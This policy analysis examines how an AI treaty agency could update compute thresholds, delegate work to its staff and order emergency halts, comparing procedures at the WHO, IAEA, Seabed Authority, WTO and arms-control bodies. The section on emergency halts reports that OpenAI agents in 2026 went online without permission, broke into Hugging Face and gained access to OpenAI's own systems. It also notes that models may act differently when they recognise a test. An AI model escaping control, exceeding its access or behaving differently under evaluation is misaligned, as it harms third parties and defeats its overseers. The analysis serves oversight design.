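Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ computing operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability by two-thirds each year. To keep banning the same capabilities, the agency would have to lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two.

The table applies each procedure to one such cut. The delays come from the cases above, and the last two columns use current shares of the world's compute (72 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in China). Compute replaces shipping tonnage in the tacit acceptance rule, and all other states are assumed to accept the cut.

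| Procedure | Months from adoption to effect | How many times too high the new threshold is by then | Compute covered if the United States objects | Compute covered if China objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified differences (ICAO) | 7.9 | 2.1 | 28% | 90% |
| Opt-out by a deadline (WHO) | 15.6 | 4.2 | 28% | 90% |
| Tacit acceptance (IMO) | At least 16 | At least 4.3 | None | 90% |
| Binding adjustment (Montreal) | 9.9 | 2.5 | 100% | 100% |

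Under tacit acceptance, the United States could stop the cut for everyone by objecting, because it hosts more than half of the world's compute, while China could exempt only itself. The rule causes less trouble at the IMO, partly because no single country has a comparable share of merchant shipping.

All four procedures are too slow if the agency waits until a threshold is out of date before it votes. It could instead schedule several cuts to the threshold in a single vote, for example one every six months for three years, much as the Montreal Protocol sets its reductions years ahead. Members would then need a new vote only if algorithms improved faster or slower than expected.

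The larger problem is that a state that opts out can still endanger the others. When a country departs from an aviation standard, most of the extra risk falls on its own airports and on aircraft that fly there. But if the United States opted out of a lower compute threshold, other countries could not keep the risk within American borders, because a dangerous model could escape, or someone could steal it and use it anywhere. Other countries would learn of the danger from the opt-out notice, but the notice would not reduce it.

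Opt-outs have also weakened limits in other fields. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected within the 90 days allowed and still hunts whales commercially. The suspension still helped many whale populations recover, because most other countries stopped. A limit on frontier AI might achieve much less if a few states opted out, because a single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe.

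Objections could also spread. If the United States opted out, Chinese developers would have to stop at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations while American ones could go up to 10²⁵. China would probably opt out too, if it still could. Under a deadline like the WHO's, each government would have a reason to wait until the last day, as the United States did in 2025, and a rival that had stayed silent would then have no time to respond. The treaty could give the other members another 60 days to opt out after any objection. This would make it safer to accept the limit initially, but it would also make it easier for one objection to undo the limit.

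Notified differences would still suit matters where departing from the rule does little harm to others, such as the format of safety reports. The Montreal procedure looks better for compute thresholds, although its 100 per cent figure covers only what states would be obliged to do. If the agency also copied the protocol's double majority and put the two AI powers in their own group, either could block the cut before it became binding.

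Governments might accept binding adjustments more readily if the treaty limited their size, for instance to a threefold cut in any year. They would also have to decide at the start what the agency could adjust. A limit on training compute does not cover the compute a model uses to answer questions, which developers can increase to improve its results. Adding a limit on that compute later would, like adding a new chemical, require ratification, which either AI power could delay for years. The founders could avoid this by listing several measures in the original treaty, some with limits too high to have any immediate effect, and letting the agency tighten them later.

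### The last exit

Even a state with no right to opt out of a decision can usually leave the treaty. A party to the Montreal Protocol can withdraw on a year's notice after four years under the protocol's limits. ICAO also requires a year's notice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, but the state must say which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice.

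A long notice period for withdrawal would give other governments time to negotiate or prepare, and inspectors could stay in the departing state's data centres until the period ended. But an AI power might hesitate to sign a treaty that it could not leave quickly if a rival cheated. Even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a court could not make the United States or China readmit inspectors, though it might declare their departure unlawful.

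When ICAO's plenary amends the organization's founding convention, it can decide that any state that fails to ratify the amendment in time will cease to be a member. If an AI agency had the same rule, a small state that depended on the other members would probably ratify. The United States might leave instead, and the agency would lose its access to most of the world's compute.

Binding adjustments therefore work only while members would rather accept them than leave. No state has left the Montreal Protocol, partly because it bars its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. An AI treaty could likewise ban chip sales to states that withdrew, but the ban would deter chip importers more than it would deter the United States, or China, which already faces American export controls.

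## Which decisions can be left to a secretariat or technical body?

Even the fastest of these procedures for changing a technical rule takes about eight months. An AI agency could act sooner if its members let the secretariat, or a separate body of experts, take some decisions without a vote. Economists and political scientists analyse such delegation with principal–agent theory, in which a principal (here, the member states) gives a task to an agent (here, the staff), who knows more about the work but may want something different.

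### What states gain and what they fear

The most obvious benefit of delegation is speed. Inspectors can choose which data centre to visit tomorrow without waiting for dozens of governments to instruct their diplomats. Experts may also agree more easily. According to Forethought, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries adopted majority voting partly because their experts accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did.

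Delegation can also make a finding more believable. Governments that distrust American intelligence about a Chinese data centre might believe neutral inspectors. But a credible finding may not restrain a powerful state. In March 2003 the IAEA's inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. They were right, but the United States, which had claimed otherwise, still invaded.

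States fear that the secretariat will make decisions they oppose, and this risk grows with the number of members needed to overrule it. Suppose the secretariat sets the compute threshold, and five council members would prefer 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁴ operations. Each member supports any change towards its own figure. If three members can replace the threshold, the secretariat can avoid being overruled only by choosing 4 × 10²⁴, because at least three members would vote to raise any lower figure and at least three would vote to reduce any higher one. If four members must agree to replace it, the secretariat can choose anything from 2 to 8 × 10²⁴. If all five must agree, it can choose anything from 1 to 16 × 10²⁴.

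Another fear is capture, in which the staff come to serve the companies they oversee or the governments that pay them. A further fear is that secrets will leak. Both are serious for AI, because a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a rival.

### Separating facts from political judgments

Members could try to give the staff questions of fact and keep the political judgments for themselves.

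| Task | What the staff could settle | What governments would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions | How to count computing operations | How strict the limit should be |
| Inspection schedules | Which sites to visit, and when | How to share the burden among members |
| Model evaluations | What a model can do in a test | How much danger to accept |
| Findings of fact | Whether a training run exceeded the threshold | Whether the state had a good excuse |
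| Response to a breach | What evidence exists | Whether to punish, and how severely |

Even a definition can contain a political choice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts operations either in the number format the developer uses or in their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ eight-bit operations would therefore break the ban on runs above 10²⁴. If the staff counted two eight-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, the same run would count as 0.75 × 10²⁴, and inspectors could approve it. This would in effect double the limit for that developer without a vote on it.

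Governments could vote once on a formula for dividing routine inspections among countries, then let the staff choose individual sites at random within it. Countries might disagree about the formula. If inspectors made 100 visits a year in proportion to each country's compute, about 72 would be in the United States and 10 in China. American officials might call that unfair, while Chinese officials might object to an equal split.

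Model evaluations would probably give the staff the most discretion. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but the result of an AI test depends on how hard the testers try, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the resulting model can do, but they think nobody can yet do this with confidence, so they propose limiting compute instead. Members of an AI agency could more safely delegate measuring compute than judging whether a model is dangerous.

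### The IAEA: staff report and governments judge

The IAEA's Statute separates reporting non-compliance from formally ruling on it. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board for a formal finding. The Board must refer such cases to the Security Council. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six of them up to 2022.

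The director-general has no vote, but can influence what the Board considers. Under the IAEA's rules, the director-general must urgently tell the Board of any fact that may require its intervention. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011) concludes that this largely lets the director-general decide whether to report. But any Board member can call a meeting, so the director-general cannot keep a subject off the agenda by staying silent.

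The Board uses discretion too. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), but waited nearly 15 months to refer the case. In June 2026 it still stopped short of a referral (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). Although the Board had a duty to report, it could evidently choose when to do so.

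The secretariat worded its statements carefully throughout. According to an IAEA report (2026), it warned Iran in January 2026 that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. This is much weaker than accusing Iran of diversion. Iran's ambassador did not deny that inspectors were shut out of the bombed sites. He argued that American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association.

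Inspectors could establish that they had no access, but whether the strikes excused Iran from granting it was a political question. Russia, China and Iran complained that the referral risked politicising a technical matter. Their complaint is only partly convincing, because deciding to do nothing would also have been political.

The IAEA's staff also cannot shut down facilities. Safeguards rules from the 1960s, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), allow the agency to ask a state to stop building or operating a main nuclear facility only if the Board explicitly decides to. The rules also require the agency to avoid hampering states' economic and technological development. An AI agency that limited training would hamper some development on purpose, so governments would have more reason to supervise its staff closely.

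### The Seabed Authority: experts recommend and silence approves

The International Seabed Authority gives its experts more power. Companies and governments that want to explore or mine the seabed submit a plan of work to the Legal and Technical Commission, whose members are experts nominated by states. The commission decides by a majority of those voting. In early 2026, 33 of its 41 members took part in its meeting, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* (2026). Seventeen votes would therefore have been enough to recommend a plan.

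Under the 1994 agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted, the Authority's Council must approve a recommended plan unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority of those voting in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council does not decide within the set time, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

If all 36 Council members vote, rejecting a recommended plan takes 24 votes, including at least three from each four-member chamber. Any two members of one such chamber, such as the investors' chamber, can therefore prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 members oppose.

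In 2014 the Council approved all seven exploration plans that the commission had recommended, according to an International Seabed Authority record. This is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the Council might have approved the plans without it. Commercial mining is more contentious. The Pew Charitable Trusts warned in a 2023 paper that the Council might have to approve a mining plan before it had adopted rules for mining, even if the vast majority of its members objected.

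The paper describes a proposal to avoid this by having the Council tell the commission to submit a report without a recommendation. The Council's ordinary two-thirds rule would then apply, and the plan's supporters would need 24 votes instead of two. An AI treaty with a similar rule should state when the experts may make a recommendation, because a recommendation can greatly change the number of votes needed.

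The commission also has few resources for a body with this much influence. Two members resigned before or during its early 2026 session, and the commission asked governments to give its members enough time and resources for each two-week meeting (International Seabed Authority, 2026). In July the Council acknowledged that the workload was still growing significantly (International Seabed Authority, *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair*, 2026). Part-time experts who depend on their governments would be a poor choice for checking AI developers, whose systems change from month to month.

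### The WTO: the winner can save its own ruling

Before the WTO opened in 1995, members of the earlier trade system adopted dispute rulings by consensus, so the losing state could block a ruling against it. Under the WTO's rules, a government that complains about another's trade barriers gets a panel of independent experts, usually three, unless the members agree by consensus not to create one. The panel assesses the facts and the law. The members must then adopt its report within 60 days unless a party appeals or they reject it by consensus. The winning state can prevent rejection on its own by objecting.

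The same reverse consensus applies to retaliation. If the losing state does not comply in time, the winner can ask to restrict trade with it, and the members must approve the request unless all of them oppose it. But the restrictions may only equal the harm the winner suffered, and an arbitrator can check the amount. This turns most of the political judgment about punishment into a calculation. An AI agency would find that calculation much harder to make, because an illegal training run might cause no damage or an enormous amount.

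Reverse consensus protects rulings only if someone is available to make them. If the parties cannot agree on a panel within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose its members. Appointments to the Appellate Body have no such fallback, so the United States could empty it by blocking new judges.

### What a reverse vote would change in an AI agency

Suppose the secretariat wants to inspect a suspected data centre, and all 27 members of the sample council described earlier vote on the inspection. The last column is based on members voting at random.

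| Rule | Votes needed to let the inspection go ahead | Votes needed to stop it | Chance that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds to approve | 18 | 10 | 6% |
| Simple majority to approve | 14 | 14 | 50% |
| Two thirds to reject | 10 | 18 | 94% |
| Three quarters to reject | 7 | 21 | 99.7% |
| Unanimity to reject | 1 | 27 | Almost 100% |

If a two-thirds rule is reversed, so that an inspection goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against it, its supporters need ten votes, the number that opponents previously needed to block it. Reversing a simple-majority rule would matter only if some members abstained or stayed away, because when all 27 vote, one side always has at least 14 votes.

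Alliances would make the rule less even-handed. Suppose again that six members always vote with the United States, that China and Russia vote together, and that the other 18 members vote at random. If rejecting an inspection takes a two-thirds vote, China's side needs 16 of the 18 to stop an inspection in China, which happens less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The American side needs 11 of the 18 to stop an inspection in the United States, which happens 24 per cent of the time.

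If rejecting an inspection required a three-quarters majority, the American side would succeed only 1.5 per cent of the time and China's side never would. China might therefore prefer the stricter rule, although it would have almost no chance of stopping an inspection on its own territory. Under either rule, the secretariat would usually get its way, so governments would care a great deal about who ran it.

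The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives its technical body less power than this, because the United States and China can each veto its proposals. Suppose the compute threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ operations, China wants 10²⁴, and the United States wants 4 × 10²⁴. The technical body could not permanently change the threshold, because China would veto an increase and the United States would veto a decrease. If both countries had to agree to overrule the body, as under the WTO's rule, it could choose any figure between 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴.

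### Who hires, pays and removes the staff?

In the same draft, the two countries would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the director-general early. Either country could presumably veto a reappointment, so a director-general who wanted a second term would have a reason to avoid offending the two countries that most needed scrutiny.

A director-general may also want another job. While the IAEA was dealing with Iran in June 2026, its head, Rafael Grossi, was running for UN secretary-general (Steiner 2026, *Von Wien nach New York?*). Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. Rivals could easily suspect Grossi of softening or sharpening reports, though his candidacy does not show that he did. A single seven-year term, followed by a ban on taking certain jobs for a few years, would reduce both temptations.

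Removing the agency's head should also require a high threshold. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The members voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, fewer than half of the states taking part were able to dismiss him. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back. An AI treaty could allow removal only for serious misconduct and only if two thirds of all members vote for it.

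Whoever pays the staff can also put pressure on them. The Seabed Authority's five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on its 15-member Finance Committee until the Authority has enough income of its own. The committee decides substantive matters by consensus, and the Council and plenary must base their budget decisions on its recommendations, so any of the five can hold up the budget. If the United States and China each paid half of an AI agency's costs, either could leave it unable to operate by withholding its share. A fee on each registered chip might be steadier, but the agency's income would then grow with computing capacity.

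Recruiting experts could be harder than raising money, because most people who have trained frontier models probably work for a few companies in the United States and China. WTO panels normally exclude citizens of the countries in dispute. If an AI agency applied that rule to a dispute between those two countries, it would exclude most of the people best able to judge the evidence.

The Seabed Authority's rules for its Finance Committee would be easier to adapt. Members may have no financial interest in the matters they handle and must not disclose confidential information, even after they leave. AI specialists would have to sell their shares in developers, so the agency would need to pay well. It could also borrow staff from government testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Two teams with different nationalities and former employers could repeat each important evaluation.

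Developers' secrets would still be hard to protect. Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations would have to submit its training code and data for review and, on request, give the technical body copies of the model, including the finished version. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments. A developer in India would therefore have to trust the staff and both governments with its secrets. The draft allows inspectors to review code and data at the developer's own site, which would reduce the risk of theft, but they would still remember what they had seen.

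## Who could order a halt in an emergency, and how fast?

A secretariat that could inspect data centres and test models might discover a danger within days, but the agency would still need a way to stop it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly the agency would have to act.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents going online without permission |
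| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| Weekend of 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | The agents gain high-level access to part of OpenAI's own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the warnings and the events of 19 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the two disclosures, and *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) gives the date of the break-in.

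The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, so a council that needed four days to vote would have decided too late. It also would not have known which company to order to stop until 21 July. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so a council could have acted in time if OpenAI had been required to report it, although the council might have judged the alert no more serious than OpenAI's staff did.

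Nothing obliged OpenAI to disclose even the attack. According to Booth, the California and New York laws on AI incidents cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In this case, a duty to report early warnings would probably have mattered more than any voting rule.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, but it makes no recommendations. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel's work will inform the next Global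 Dialogue, in May 2027, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects corporate liability. They have a point, since the panel itself says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But liability mostly applies after the damage is done. Whether the failure was technical or corporate, someone needed to stop the test in June or July, and the only people who could stop it chose not to.

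### Emergency procedures in four organisations

Several treaties already let an organisation act quickly without waiting for its full membership.

| Measure | Who starts it | What members can do | Time for a decision | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | 31 of 41 Council members can stop it | 12 hours | None in the convention's first 25 years |
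| On-site inspection, nuclear test ban | Any member state | 30 of 51 Council members must approve it | 96 hours | None, because the treaty is not in force |
| International health emergency, World Health Organization | The director-general, after hearing experts | Members have no vote | No fixed limit | Eight declarations from 2009 to 2024 |
| Oil sharing, International Energy Agency | The secretariat, by finding a 7 per cent shortfall | A special majority can stop it | Up to eight days, then 15 more to carry it out | None in the agency's first 50 years |

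Only the World Health Organization (WHO) has used its procedure, which is also the only one of the four that does not bind states.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council may stop a challenge inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected cannot vote, but the threshold is still three quarters of all 41 members. If both states sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them are absent or abstain.

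The 12-hour limit applies to the Council, not the inspectors. Once inspectors reach the country, the convention's verification annex gives the host up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A developer could move or copy a model in that time. The OPCW (2025), which carries out the inspections, records that successive review conferences have asked its staff to be ready for a challenge inspection. States may hesitate to request one because the accused state could request one in return.

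Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), the director-general must acknowledge an inspection request within two hours and notify the accused state within six hours. That state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour to start. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days, and they then carry on unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop them. An AI agency could apply similar rules to a halt, setting a high voting threshold to begin it and then keeping it in place unless a majority votes to end it.

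At the WHO, a single official, the director-general, decides whether an outbreak is an emergency. If the director-general and the country where the outbreak began cannot agree within 48 hours that it is one, the director-general consults a committee of experts and then makes the final decision. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine advisers opposed it and six supported it.

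This broke a deadlock among the experts, but it was not especially fast. The committee had advised against a declaration a month earlier, and by the time Tedros acted, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries. Governments probably tolerate this power because it leads only to recommendations, which expire after three months unless the director-general extends them.

The International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, has the most automatic procedure. After the secretariat finds an oil shortfall, a committee has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The governing board then has 48 hours to meet. Unless it votes against sharing oil within another 48 hours, members must carry out the measures within 15 days.

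Sweden unsuccessfully asked the agency to activate sharing during the 1979 oil crisis. Members have preferred to release oil from their reserves together, as they did in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. An automatic procedure may therefore make officials reluctant to issue the finding that triggers it. The head of an AI agency might likewise hesitate to call a training run dangerous if doing so would automatically shut down a data centre.

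### The thirty-day clause

The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its director-general act without prior approval when waiting would pose a security risk. The director-general may immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days and continues after that only if the Executive Council approves, so either the United States or China can end it at that point.

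Suppose an American developer is halfway through an approved training run of 5 × 10²³ operations, below the draft's limit of 10²⁴. A new algorithm makes runs of that size much more dangerous, and the director-general lowers the limit to 10²³. The United States must halt the run, because the draft obliges members to halt any run they discover above the limit. If the United States refuses to approve the lower limit, the limit returns to 10²⁴ after 30 days and the developer can finish.

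The technical body can also pause a single run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. The draft sets no time limit on such a pause, but either Council member can veto the pause.

It is less clear whether a Council member could veto a thirty-day change on its first day. One clause gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions, while another says that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". If an early veto were possible, the United States could cancel an emergency change within hours, and the thirty-day period would mean little. The emergency clause also does not stop the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. A final treaty would need to rule out both early vetoes and repeat changes.

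### One training run under four rules

Suppose inspectors report that a training run is producing a dangerous model and will finish in ten days. The sample council of 27 must decide whether to halt it. As before, the United States and six other members always vote together, China and Russia always vote against them, and the remaining 18 vote at random. Each side opposes a halt on its own territory and supports one on its rival's.

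The table uses the test ban's 96-hour limit for ordinary votes and the Chemical Weapons Convention's 12-hour limit for the reverse vote. In a reverse vote, the halt takes effect unless two thirds of the members reject it. The last two columns give the chance that the halt survives the vote.

| Rule | Time to a decision | Who can stop the halt | Run in the United States | Run in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
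| Council majority | Up to 4 days | 14 members | 12% | 88% |
| Consensus | Up to 4 days | The host alone | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse vote | 12 hours | 18 members | 76% | More than 99.9% |
| Director-general's order, with a majority vote after 30 days | Immediate | Nobody for 30 days, then 14 members | 12% at the vote | 88% at the vote |

Under majority rule, the developer could complete 40 per cent of the remaining work before the council decided. A two-thirds requirement would make a halt much less likely in either country.

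The director-general's order is the only one of the four that is sure to pause the run. Even if the council then votes it down, the developer will have lost a month. An AI power would probably object to this rule more than to the others, because it would have no lawful way to keep the run going in the meantime.

A reverse vote narrows but does not close the gap between the two countries. It also changes the effect of abstentions. Suppose nine of the 18 independent members abstain to avoid offending Washington, and the other nine split five to four in favour of halting an American run. Under majority rule the halt fails by 7 votes to 11, but under a reverse vote it stands, because rejecting it takes 18 votes and only 11 were cast against it.

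If the host lost its vote, halting an American run under majority rule would still take 14 of the remaining 26 votes, so the chance of a halt would stay at 12 per cent. Under the reverse vote, the chance would rise from 76 to 88 per cent, because the American side would have one fewer vote towards the 18 it needed.

The scenario gives the council ten days. Training runs often last weeks or months, so a four-day vote may be fast enough if inspectors notice the danger early. Even 12 hours could be too slow to stop agents already attacking other computers, as in July. The treaty could instead list events after which the host must stop the system immediately, without a vote.

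### The cost of a false alarm

A mistaken halt would be expensive, but its direct cost may be small compared with the damage a justified halt could prevent. Suppose the agency stops a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware costs about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $64 million of that.

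Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, D the damage a halt would prevent, and C the cost of a false alarm. On these terms alone, a halt is worth ordering if

pD > (1 − p)C.

If D is $10 billion and C is $64 million, p only has to be about 0.6 per cent, or one genuine alarm in 160.

A developer could lose much more by falling behind a rival. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 30-day halt would use up a sixth of that lead. If the lost month cost the developer another $2 billion, about one alarm in six would have to be genuine to justify the halts.

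False alarms would also make governments less willing to obey the next order, and an official criticised for acting too soon may well wait too long the next time. Critics accused the WHO of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic, which turned out to be fairly mild. In 2014 the WHO took more than four months after Guinea reported Ebola to declare an emergency, and the epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000 people.

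The commercial stakes would tempt states to abuse the procedure. China or the United States could request halts to the other's runs to help its own developers. The test-ban treaty offers some protection by requiring that inspection requests rest on monitoring data or lawfully gathered technical intelligence. If a state files an abusive request, the Council can charge it for the costs, suspend its right to make requests, or bar it from the Council for a time. For AI, suspending that right would probably deter abuse better than charging for the inspection, since delaying a rival could be worth far more than the inspection costs.

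If the agency halted all runs above a certain size, as the draft superintelligence treaty would allow, a malicious request would lose most of its advantage because the accuser's own developers would have to stop too. But a false alarm would then delay many companies by a month, rather than just one company, so this option suits dangers from a shared method better than those from one developer's mistake.

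### Expiry, review and compensation

An expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken order, but it also lets the host know how long it has to wait. Under the thirty-day clause, a developer could keep its chips and staff in place and resume on day 31 if its government withheld approval. A shorter order followed by a reverse vote would be harder to wait out. For example, the director-general could stop a run for seven days, and the halt would then continue for another 30 unless two thirds of the council rejected it. To prevent endless renewals, the treaty could require new evidence for any further order.

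The treaty could also require a second approval before an order took effect, perhaps from two of three on-call scientists from different countries. This might add an hour or two, but it would make it harder for one government to control the process by influencing the director-general. Afterwards, independent reviewers could publish the evidence, leaving out anything that would help others build a dangerous system. They should also examine the director-general's decisions not to act, because otherwise the director-general could avoid criticism by never issuing an order.

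Compensation has a precedent in the law of the sea. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship suspected of piracy. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship must be compensated for any loss. An AI agency could apply the same test and pay for the time that chips sat idle, which is fairly easy to value. It would probably have to exclude lost market position, because nobody could estimate that reliably and the claims could bankrupt the agency.

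Compensation for a halt should come from a fund that all members pay into, so that the director-general does not have to weigh each order against the staff budget. Developers that report their own problems have an especially good claim to compensation. After South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If an honest report led to an uncompensated halt, other developers might not report their problems. A developer that hid evidence should not be compensated.

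### If the host refuses

An emergency order would go to the host government, which alone could enforce it at the data centre. To enforce it within hours, the government would need an official on duty at all times and a national law that let that official stop a private company's computers. Without such a law, even a willing government might spend days in court. Members could hold regular drills to test these arrangements and find out whether a government could carry out an order at all.

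A government could refuse to obey a halt order. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, six months before it suspended its participation in the treaty, according to Wasil and colleagues. The American response included cancelling Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, after investigators blamed its air force for chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Neither response could have stopped a training run with ten days left, and an AI power with a permanent seat on the Security Council could veto action there.

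A host seems most likely to refuse to halt a run when the run could bring a military or commercial lead, and less likely when a system has already escaped its developer's control, because the host's own companies and public agencies would be in danger too. OpenAI paused some of its model work after the July incident without an international order, as Sabin reported. After an escape, an agency could still help by tracing the systems across borders and asking several governments to act at once. It could also order rivals to pause, which would make it easier for the host to stop its own developer.
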